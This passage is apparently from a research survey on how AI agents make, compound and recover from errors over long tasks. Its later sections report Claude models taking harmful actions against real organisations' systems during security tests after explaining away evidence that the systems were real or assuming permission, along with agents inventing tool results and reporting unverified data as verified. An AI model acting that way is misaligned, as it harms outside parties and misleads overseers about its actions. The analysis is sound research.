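With self-correction, the assumption that the model never recovers from an error no longer holds. If the model repairs half of its errors without adding steps or new errors, the share of steps that leave a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of success falls to half at about 139 steps. If it repairs 90% of them, that point moves to about 693 steps. The chance of success still declines exponentially, because any step can leave an uncorrected error, but more slowly.

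A check can cancel this gain if it also makes correct steps wrong. Suppose it fixes half of the wrong steps but breaks 0.5% of the correct ones. The error rate after checking is $0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.005$, or 0.995%, and the horizon is back to about 69 steps.

Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, even though it looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps.

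LeCun's version counts tokens, but some tokens are more dangerous than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula overstates the problem when errors aren't independent, and it separates tokens by how much distant text depends on them. Qwen3-8B scores 63.3% on AIME 2024 with an average of 11,395 tokens. If every token carried the same independent risk of a fatal error, that risk would be only about one in 25,000. Either the model rarely makes serious errors or it recovers from many of them.

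### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

Errors can also depend on each other in a way that makes results worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a turn-by-turn version of their word-sum task. The user sends one word at a time, and the model looks up the word's number in a dictionary in the prompt, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model gets the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the user, so it only has to carry out the steps.

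The team ran four Qwen3 models and three Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy were the same on every turn, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the difficulty was in doing both while keeping track of the total.

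Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. After a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, so earlier mistakes also make new ones more likely, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

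The measure compares each answer with the one before it, so a wrong history doesn't automatically make the next answer wrong. If the history gives a total of 118 when the true total is 120, and the next word is worth 7, an answer of 125 counts as right.

Three larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of models' ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt, which may also lead them to pick up a pattern of errors from their own answers. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) had proposed a similar explanation for some arithmetic errors, in which the model detects that its output so far is wrong and continues as if producing wrong output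 were the task.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) supports this with multiple-choice science questions. It planted randomly chosen wrong answers in the conversation and checked whether seven open models, when they answered wrongly, repeated one of them. The models became more susceptible as more wrong answers were planted, and seeing earlier answers made them more confident even when those answers were wrong.

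### Why thinking models were unaffected

Asking for a chain of thought did not remove self-conditioning. The Gemma 3 models still got worse as the errors in their history increased. Sinha and colleagues generated flawed reasoning to match the wrong totals in that history, because putting a wrong total after correct reasoning would mainly show how a model handles a contradiction.

Qwen3 models with thinking on had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in their earlier answers, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards completing the task, which may weaken the models' tendency to continue whatever came before. Or the models may have approached each turn afresh because the experiment deleted their reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning traces don't refer back to earlier answers, which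 fits the second explanation.

If deletion is the reason, the models stopped depending on their past errors without correcting them. A model that correctly adds 7 to the wrong total of 118 gets full marks for that turn, even though it hasn't noticed the error and its new total is still wrong. A model that ignores the 118 and adds up all the words again may reach the true total of 127, but it never discovers that it had reported a wrong one. Missing an error matters more for an agent, because the effects of its mistakes persist. If the settings-file agent started afresh, it might find the live file, but it would have no reason to undo its changes to the manual and the test.

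The experiment can't separate the effect of training a model to reason from the effect of deleting its old reasoning. The models that reasoned on request kept their old reasoning in the history, while the models trained to reason did not. The researchers couldn't delete it for both, because the models that reasoned on request then stopped reasoning. A fairer test would also keep the old reasoning of the models trained to reason. Many current agents already keep theirs, and they could be more vulnerable to their own past errors than the Qwen3 models were.

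The single-pass models also lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns. That works for a running total because the latest value is all the model needs, but an agent may need a fact it read 50 steps earlier. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes this trade-off in small-model agents, which tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. Clearing the failed call from the context removes the example they might copy, but also the diagnosis of what went wrong.

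Telling the models to recheck the total at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that another team had annotated. They estimate that something like it occurred in 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 33% on WebShop, where agents shop online, and 20% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. These are rough judgements, since an agent that repeats an action may be influenced by its earlier mistakes or may just have no better idea.

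### Longer tasks can make the same steps harder

A reasoning model can fail more often as tasks get longer even if its past errors don't affect it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two such models a starting digit and a list of multiplications and additions to apply to it, and asked for the value after every step. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step one, so Zhao could compare a model's performance on the same steps in both.

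In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. The effect appeared in three more experiments. In the last of these, gpt-oss-20b was 31.5 percentage points less likely to get the first 48 steps right when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B made errors at a higher rate in the second half of the 48 steps. If the chance of error were constant, its chance of completing 48 steps without an error would be the square of its chance of completing 24. Its actual success rate was, on average, 49.5 percentage points lower than that. The formula $p^t$, which assumes a constant chance of error, can therefore be too optimistic even for a reasoning model.

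Longer lists in the prompt caused most of the harm to Qwen3-8B's early steps and about half of that to gpt-oss-20b's. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens, far fewer than are usually associated with long-context problems. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. But an agent can restart this way only if something has confirmed that its work so far is correct.

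Other studies also report sharp declines on long, repetitive tasks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy typically collapsed at lengths of about 10 to 300, well within the models' context windows, and it models the errors as spreading through the whole output. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose instead that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, which weighs earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. On this account, a model can fail at step 200 even if it has the right method. Their two-parameter formula closely matched the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models on a variety of tasks, with some deviations.

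A long context may also reduce checking. In *Reasoning Shift*, unrelated material in the prompt made models less likely to start additional self-checks and made the checks less effective. Forced checks also helped more when the researchers removed that material. An agent's context grows with every action, so the agent might check less just as its task gets harder.

All these tasks are artificial. The models get no observations that could reveal a mistake, such as the error an agent sees when a program fails to run.

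### What success rates can reveal about recovery

Data on real agent tasks come mainly from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on software and research tasks and records how long people need for each one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple rule fits METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve. The rule is that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need. Under this rule, every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

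Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, and METR estimated that it reached that level on 15-minute tasks. A constant failure rate also implies that an agent can reach 99% reliability only on tasks about one seventieth as long as its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For this model, that is under a minute.

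Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that current agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. But a constant failure rate doesn't imply poor recovery. Suppose one agent makes a serious error in 1% of minutes and never repairs any, while another makes one in 10% of minutes and repairs 90% of them. Both make an unrepaired error in 1% of minutes, so they have the same half-life. A constant failure rate means only that unrepaired errors occur at the same rate throughout the task.

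Human success declines more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thinks people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but also notes that the data mix people of different ability. If some people rarely fail and others often do, the average success rate declines more slowly even if each person has a constant failure rate.

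Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the time scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if it is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ at about 0.37 for humans and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and took the gap as a sign that humans correct errors better. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February 2026 that agents' failure rates probably do decline.

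In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Hilton explains the data without assuming that errors accumulate. On this account, a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard step, and the agent fails if it can't do that step. The chance of success is $n_M/(n_M + n_T)$, where $n_M$ represents the model's strength and $n_T$ is proportional to the task's length.

The table compares these accounts for an agent or person that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, using percentages calculated from the formulas.

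| Account | Success at one eighth of that length | At twice the length | At eight times the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 92% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Hardest step decides | 89% | 33% | 11% |
| Hamilton's curve, $\kappa = 0.6$ | 82% | 35% | 9% |
| Hamilton's curve, $\kappa = 0.37$ (humans) | 73% | 41% | 22% |

Hilton's account and the curve with $\kappa = 0.6$ give similar figures on long tasks, although Hilton's has a constant failure rate during a task and no recovery. Hamilton also found that the new curve fitted no better overall than METR's original, and cautions that the estimates rest on limited data.

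A falling failure rate may reflect differences between tasks, as Ord suggested in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. The agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate would predict 25% for the two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall, but the agent hasn't become more reliable on any task. When Zhao simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant failure rate, fitting Hamilton's type of curve gave a $\kappa$ of 0.53.

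Zhao then used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks to separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in the failure rate during a task. There was no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and there were signs that it rises for several leading models. But the analysis assumes that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be as a complete task, and Zhao's experiments show that this can be false.

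So METR's success rates record only whether a run succeeded in the end, not how well the agent recovered from mistakes. An agent may make and repair several mistakes while a person works for one minute. METR (2026) warns that a time horizon measures how much human labour an agent can replace, not how long it can work alone, and that the estimates are imprecise. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

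### Agents with and without reasoning

*Compositional Investigation*, a paper by C and Yashwanth at the ICML conference in 2026, provides the most direct comparison. It tested six leading models on five faults in software made up of several connected services. The agent had to gather evidence, trace the fault across services, find the faulty code and fix it. A program then checked whether the fault was gone. The three reasoning variants each fixed all five faults, and the three non-reasoning variants each fixed one. Grok 4.1 Fast was tested both ways and fixed five with reasoning and one without.

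Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is a major strength, but five faults is a very small sample. The two versions of Grok differed on four of them, always in favour of reasoning. If reasoning made no difference, all four would favour it by chance one time in 16. The agreement between models makes chance a less likely explanation, although they were all tested on the same five faults.

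Most of the failures were runs that never finished. C and Yashwanth conclude that reasoning helps an agent settle on intermediate conclusions and move to the next stage. That is an advantage, but it differs from noticing that a conclusion was wrong. An agent that keeps gathering evidence until it runs out of steps may not have made a mistake.

In *Think Fast and Slow*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used far more tasks, running several models on 200 simulations each of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text-based environment with primary-school science tasks.

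| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Average | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.0% | 6.0% | 29.0% | 1,092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73.0% | 40.0% | 56.5% | 11,367 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 22.5% | 42.0% | 935 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.0% | 54.0% | 64.0% | 4,738 |

The gaps between V3 and R1 are much too large to be chance, though they reflect R1's training as well as its deliberation.

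Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, found no such advantage on ALFWorld. R1 scored 83.6% and GPT-4o 89.1%, a difference of only three tasks out of 55. GPT-4o's score was almost 28 points higher than in the study by Yang, Ye and colleagues, which used an earlier version of the model. The choice of tasks, prompts and model version can evidently affect scores more than reasoning does.

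Reasoning had a clearer advantage on planning tests. R1 produced a valid plan 93.6% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best single-pass model. When an unexpected event made the plan unworkable, R1 revised it successfully 81.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude. This replanning test is closer to self-correction than most agent tests are, but the prompt includes what has changed, so the model doesn't have to discover the problem.

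### When deliberation takes the place of action

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models could call a suitable tool with the right inputs. GPT-4o scored 89.2% and R1 only 16.2%, because R1 tended to make up a result when no live one was available. This is dangerous for self-correction because an invented result can't contradict the model's assumption. For example, the settings-file agent could report that the 60-second limit had passed a test the agent never ran.

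The finding may not apply to reasoning models in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.5% with thinking on, close to the single-pass models. R1 and a Gemini thinking model had identical scores, which did not change when the agents could reflect on their failures and retry. Something about the test, such as how it handled missing results, may have caused much of the problem.

Small models can do much worse after training on another model's reasoning. In the tests by Yang, Ye and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 26.5% on the two household and science environments. A version trained on R1's reasoning scored 2.5% while writing 24 times as many tokens. The drop could be due to too much deliberation or to the model becoming worse at writing actions in the required format.

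A training experiment by the same team gives better evidence that agents can think too much. The researchers defined four levels of deliberation, from an immediate response to detailed planning that simulates several possible actions. Qwen2.5-7B trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives every step in a successful run the same credit, used the deepest level for 76.8% of its steps on ALFWorld. The team's method gives more credit to the level that makes the model most confident in a successful action. With this method, the share fell to 12.3% and success rose from 83.5% to 92.5%.

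Many steps don't need much thought. After an agent opens the bathroom door, for example, its next action is usually to go in. The results don't show whether the better-trained agent also caught more of its errors, because the new method changed how it learned every action.

### Fewer errors or more repairs

R1's advantage over V3 is not in itself evidence that it corrects more of its mistakes, and the same is true of Claude Sonnet 5.5's gains at higher effort in *TuringSpace*. By the horizon formula, cutting an agent's error rate from 1% to 0.5% of steps has the same effect as leaving it at 1% and repairing half the errors. *Compositional Underdetermination in AI Agents* makes the general point that an agent's success rate can fit several incompatible explanations of how it succeeded, and calls for diagnostic tests alongside the scores.

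*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) separately measures how often a model's reasoning fails in question answering and how often the model recovers. On MathVista and MMMU, two tests that combine text and images, the thinking models mostly failed less often. Logical failures appeared in 32 to 45% of their responses, compared with 53 to 55% for the single-pass models, and recovery rates were similar. On tests that reward step-by-step calculation, including one of visual puzzles, the thinking models recovered two to three times as often as the single-pass models.

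On LogiQA2, a logic test, the single-pass models instead recovered more often and scored 58.4%, compared with 54.1% for the thinking models. Where reasoning helped, it did so by preventing errors on some tests and by repairing them on others. The DeepSeek and Grok comparisons measure only whether agents finished their tasks, so they can't show how much prevention and repair each contributed.

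## How often agents recover from errors in recorded runs

To measure recovery directly, researchers have to read the record of each run and mark the agent's errors and whether it corrected them. Several groups did this in 2026. The recovery rates they found vary from under a fifth to about two thirds, largely because the groups defined errors differently and read different kinds of runs.

### Recovery on desktop and web tasks

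The most detailed counts come from ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 agent runs that Duan and colleagues published in October 2026. In 986 of the runs, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 worked in browsers, documents and spreadsheets on a desktop computer. In the other 273, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort carried out tasks on websites. The researchers marked 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725.

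For each error, the researchers wrote down an observable state that would show the agent had fixed it, such as a form field containing the right city. They counted the agent as having recovered only if a later observation matched that state, even if the agent said it had fixed the problem. Failed repairs counted as part of the same error, but an error that came back after a successful repair counted as a new one.

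Two language models labelled the runs, and then three researchers checked every label. The researchers couldn't see each other's judgements, but they could see the models' labels, which may have influenced them. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and settled the labels together.

The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The per-run figures in this table are calculated from the study's counts.

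| Agent's model | Runs | Errors | Errors per run | Recovered | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Sonnet 4.5 recovered from errors far more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap was about as large (64.4% against 43.8%) on tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, so easier tasks don't explain it. Sonnet 4.5 also made about half as many errors per run. Its lower error rate alone would have left 0.55 errors unrepaired per run, and its higher recovery rate alone would have left 0.66, so the two contributed about equally to the improvement. Kimi K2.5 recovered less often than Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer errors unrepaired because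 it made fewer.

The low rate on web tasks is harder to interpret. GPT-5 ran in a different harness on different tasks, and the records of its runs contain no screenshots. The researchers could confirm a recovery only from text feedback and details of the page elements the agent selected, so they may have missed recoveries that a screenshot would have shown.

When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, and agents typically noticed the error after about one step. The slowest recovery took 78 steps. The medians cover only errors that agents repaired, so they don't show how long a typical error lasts. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the researchers could find no point where the agent recognised the error.

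Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from a repair. After recovering from one error, an agent recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. This is weak evidence of learning, because some types of error are easier to repair than others. An agent that clicks the wrong field and fixes it will probably fix the same slip again. The study also pairs each repaired error with every later one in the run, so an agent that makes and repairs the same slip five times adds ten successful pairs, even though repeating the mistake could equally be seen as a failure to learn.

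### What repairs contribute to finishing the task

Agents that repaired all of their labelled errors completed the task 60.0% of the time, compared with 18.0% for those that repaired only some and 20.6% for those that repaired none.

Partial repair may be useful, because the partly repaired runs probably include harder tasks. A run can be partly repaired only if the agent makes at least two errors, whereas one error is enough to put a run in either of the other groups. Still, the results are consistent with a single unrepaired error often causing a task to fail.

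The 60.0% success rate is arguably more worrying, because in the other 40% of these runs the agent repaired every error the researchers had marked and still failed. Some of these agents may have run out of steps, but others probably made an error that nobody labelled. A false assumption, unlike a misplaced click, may leave no visible sign in the record. Agents are also less likely to repair errors that leave no sign, so the true recovery rate may be lower than 54.8%.

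No agent comes close to being reliable in the strictest sense, which is recovering from nearly every serious error. Sonnet 4.5 had the best rate and still left about a third of its errors unrepaired. If its errors were independent, it would repair all of them in only 29% of the runs with three errors. We also can't tell from the data how often the agents made things worse by doubting themselves, because the study doesn't separately count correct steps that an agent needlessly undid.

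An agent with this record could still be useful if someone knew which errors it would fail to repair. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor that reads the task and up to five of the agent's steps, ending with the error. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors the agent would not repair, depending on the agent's model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. But they gave the predictor the location of each error, so in practice something else would have to find the error first.

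### Why another study found recovery from under a fifth of errors

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) reports a much lower recovery rate. Before their training experiments, Li and Cai examined runs by Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use. BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn involves calling functions over several turns, and τ²-Bench involves serving simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. GPT-5.6 Terra read each run, listed every wrong step and judged whether the agent later corrected it.

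| Test | Runs with an error | Steps that were wrong | Wrong steps repaired | Runs with errors in which all were repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn | 79.4% | 16.3% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| τ²-Bench | 96.0% | 28.7% | 17.5% | 3.4% |
| Overall | 83.7% | 19.5% | 18.7% | 14.2% |

BFCL-v3 has a weight of about 74% in every column of the overall row, even though the columns have different denominators. The overall figures are therefore not exact pooled rates, but the share of repaired steps would be between 17.5% and 19.2% under any weighting.

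Model size probably explains some of the difference from ReInBench, since Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the models behind the desktop agents. Differences in how errors are counted also affect the rates. Suppose an agent fills in a wrong field and fixes it at once, then makes the same invalid tool call nine times and gives up. Under ReInBench's rules, that is two errors and one recovery, a rate of 50%. Li and Cai's judge lists each wrong step separately, so it would find ten errors and one recovery, a rate of 10%.

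The two studies also define errors differently. Duan and colleagues use a broad definition that includes a click in the wrong place that the next screenshot will reveal. Li and Cai count a step as an error only if it was clearly wrong given what the agent already knew. An agent that makes such an error has already overlooked or misused the information it needed, so it may be less likely to correct itself.

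Agents sometimes repair this kind of error. In an example from Li and Cai, a user wants a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 renminbi. The agent calls one tool to convert the amount to dollars and, in the same step, calls another to set the limit to 20,000. The first tool returns 2,857.14. The agent then recognises in its reasoning that it has entered renminbi where the second tool expects dollars, and changes the limit.

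A third definition gives a rate between the other two. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people find the first mistake in 2,518 runs on software, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. They counted a mistake only if it took the agent off every path that could still solve the task. They counted a recovery only if the agent solved the task, so an agent that fixed its first mistake but failed because of a second one had not recovered. Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake and never detected the mistake in 38.5%.

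Feedback from the environment greatly affected recovery, while the harness had little influence. The software agents often failed to notice their mistakes, but recovered when the environment revealed the errors. The terminal agents more often noticed that something was wrong, but received less help in fixing it and stayed stuck. These results suggest that a model's recovery rate means little unless we know what feedback its environment provides.

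Rahman and colleagues also give a reason to distrust labels made by language models. They asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each run. Measured against human labels, the best result was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra was not among the six, and listing errors is a different task from finding the first one, so we can't tell how accurate Li and Cai's labels are. Li and Cai ran the judge three times and averaged the results, which evens out random variation but would not correct an error the judge makes every time.

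### Evidence that the agents had and did not use

Errors tend to occur early in failed runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents that worked in a terminal. A language model drafted the labels and people finalised them. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half had passed the point of no return by about step 12. The first outwardly visible sign of trouble came by about step 16 in half of the runs, often too late for the agent to recover.

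"No return" only means that the agent did not recover after that point. The labellers knew how each run ended, and a decisive error is much easier to identify in hindsight than while the agent is still working.

Other failed runs contained warnings that the agents could have used. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a Villanova University study, examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions that required searching, browsing or calculation. In each run, the researchers looked for the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. In the question-answering runs, this error typically appeared 18% of the way through.

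In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. According to the paper, these 60 runs are the 88% of the 68 in which no agent acted on the evidence.

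Detecting errors did not help much either. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, but no response completely removed the faulty belief or plan. Typically, an agent noticed that it was repeating itself and chose a different action, but kept the belief that had caused the loop. The settings-file agent would do the same if, after seeing a request time out, it concluded that 60 seconds was too short and raised the number in the leftover file to 90.

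These results don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because all 95 runs had failed and the researchers deliberately chose errors whose effects lasted until the failure. An error that an agent had fully repaired would not have qualified, so almost by definition no response completely worked. The researchers did find repairs while checking their labels. In 11 runs, they placed the origin of the failure later than earlier human labellers had, usually because the agent had repaired the error the humans had marked and then failed because of another one.

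The labels also come from a language model, with a separate copy of Claude reading each run. They were within one step of the earlier human labels in 59% of the 88 runs that could be compared. The researchers hadn't yet had people check a sample, and they expect such a check to change some labels.

Some runs crashed before the agents could correct their mistakes, so counting them as failures to recover makes agents look worse than they are. In many of the runs the researchers read, a content filter blocked a request from the lead agent, and the harness then ended the run and printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search found this crash in 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the public collection they had sampled from.

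### Beliefs that agents never revised

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined successful runs as well as failures. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in two harnesses. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a limited amount of solution by adding chemicals and watching for changes.

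To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers turned 626 of the runs into diagrams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgement, then linked each item to any others it bore on. The researchers searched the diagrams for patterns, such as a test result that the agent never used. The agent left at least one piece of evidence unused in 68% of the runs and never revised a hypothesis in 71%. Only 26% contained a revision prompted by contrary evidence.

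These figures look bad partly because of how the researchers defined the patterns. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. A run counts as ignoring evidence if even one result goes unused, which is more likely in a run with many results. Unused evidence was most common on the procedural tasks (82%), where many results may not have needed a response, and less common on tasks where the agent had to test hypotheses (60%).

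The breakdown by model shows why the pattern is hard to read:

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and revised its hypotheses most often, but it was also the most likely to leave some evidence unused, having gathered more through its larger number of tool calls. The last two rows are the most relevant to self-correction because both start from a conflict between the evidence and a belief. Revisions appeared in nearly twice as many of Claude's runs as unresolved contradictions did, while the two were about equally common for GPT-4o. A run can contain both patterns, so these shares are not recovery rates, but they suggest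 that agents respond to contradictions more often than the headline figures imply.

The labelling probably also exaggerates how often agents ignored results. The labelling model had instructions to mark only what the text stated explicitly and to leave out uncertain links. If an agent used a result without saying so, the diagram would show the result as ignored. Chen and colleagues found that models often correct errors without comment. Three experts checked 25 labelled runs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they mostly judged whether existing labels were correct, which is a weak test for links the model left out.

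Repeated attempts provide stronger evidence. On the two hardest hypothesis-testing domains, the chance of succeeding on all of four to six attempts at a task fell below 5%. Ríos-García and colleagues also restarted agents partway through earlier successful runs. One or two good opening steps were enough to improve results on procedural tasks, but on hypothesis-testing tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

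### When models discounted signs that a system was real

False assumptions have also caused real harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions against other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a fictional exercise with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet from the start. The models saw many signs that the description was false.

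Claude Mythos 5 mostly interpreted those signs as part of the exercise. To test whether it could recognise them, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier context. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not commented either way on the rest.

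This resembles the blind spot that Tsui found for errors in a model's own reply. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the fresh copies were asked a direct question and had not been told that there was no internet access. That instruction could reasonably affect how a model interprets the evidence, but it doesn't justify continuing to explain the evidence away as it accumulates.

A second, unreleased Anthropic model did investigate. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system, while the model had judged 31% that way in its original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

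This model later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic restarted the run from that point many times and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. A single recorded recovery can therefore be mostly luck, which is a problem for any study that examines each run only once. When Anthropic added a statement to the model's reasoning that the situation was real, the model stopped every time.

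Recognising an error did not always change what a model did. At one point in the Mythos 5 run, adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from continuing by the original route. So part of the problem was that the model was willing to take the risk, which better detection would not have fixed.

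The model's own recent actions also seemed to make it more likely to continue. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were part of the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it analysed in depth.

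In one recorded run, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of replays. When asked directly whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It apparently had what it needed to correct the assumption, but rarely questioned it unprompted.

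We can't estimate how common such errors are from these incidents, because Anthropic found them by searching a very large number of records for signs of internet access and harm, and a model that realised its mistake early would not have caused an incident. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Whenever the newer models acted harmfully, they had first correctly described the environment as simulated.

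### Whether reasoning improves recovery

ReInBench, ReflectPO, the Villanova study and the AI-scientists study don't compare how often the same model recovers from errors with reasoning on and off, which is the comparison that would matter most here. The tests that switched reasoning on and off in an agent, such as the one with Grok 4.1 Fast, measured only whether the agent finished the task.

Comparing different models is a poor way to isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models can differ in many other ways. In the AI-scientists study, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B left evidence unused in far fewer runs than the single-pass model GPT-4o, but it also revised its hypotheses less often after contrary evidence. If the labelled text left out some of GPT-OSS's deliberation, its diagrams would be missing some of its revisions.

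The Qwen3-8B results show that reasoning doesn't guarantee recovery. The model, which Li and Cai list in its thinking mode, repaired under a fifth of its wrong steps. They report no results with thinking off.

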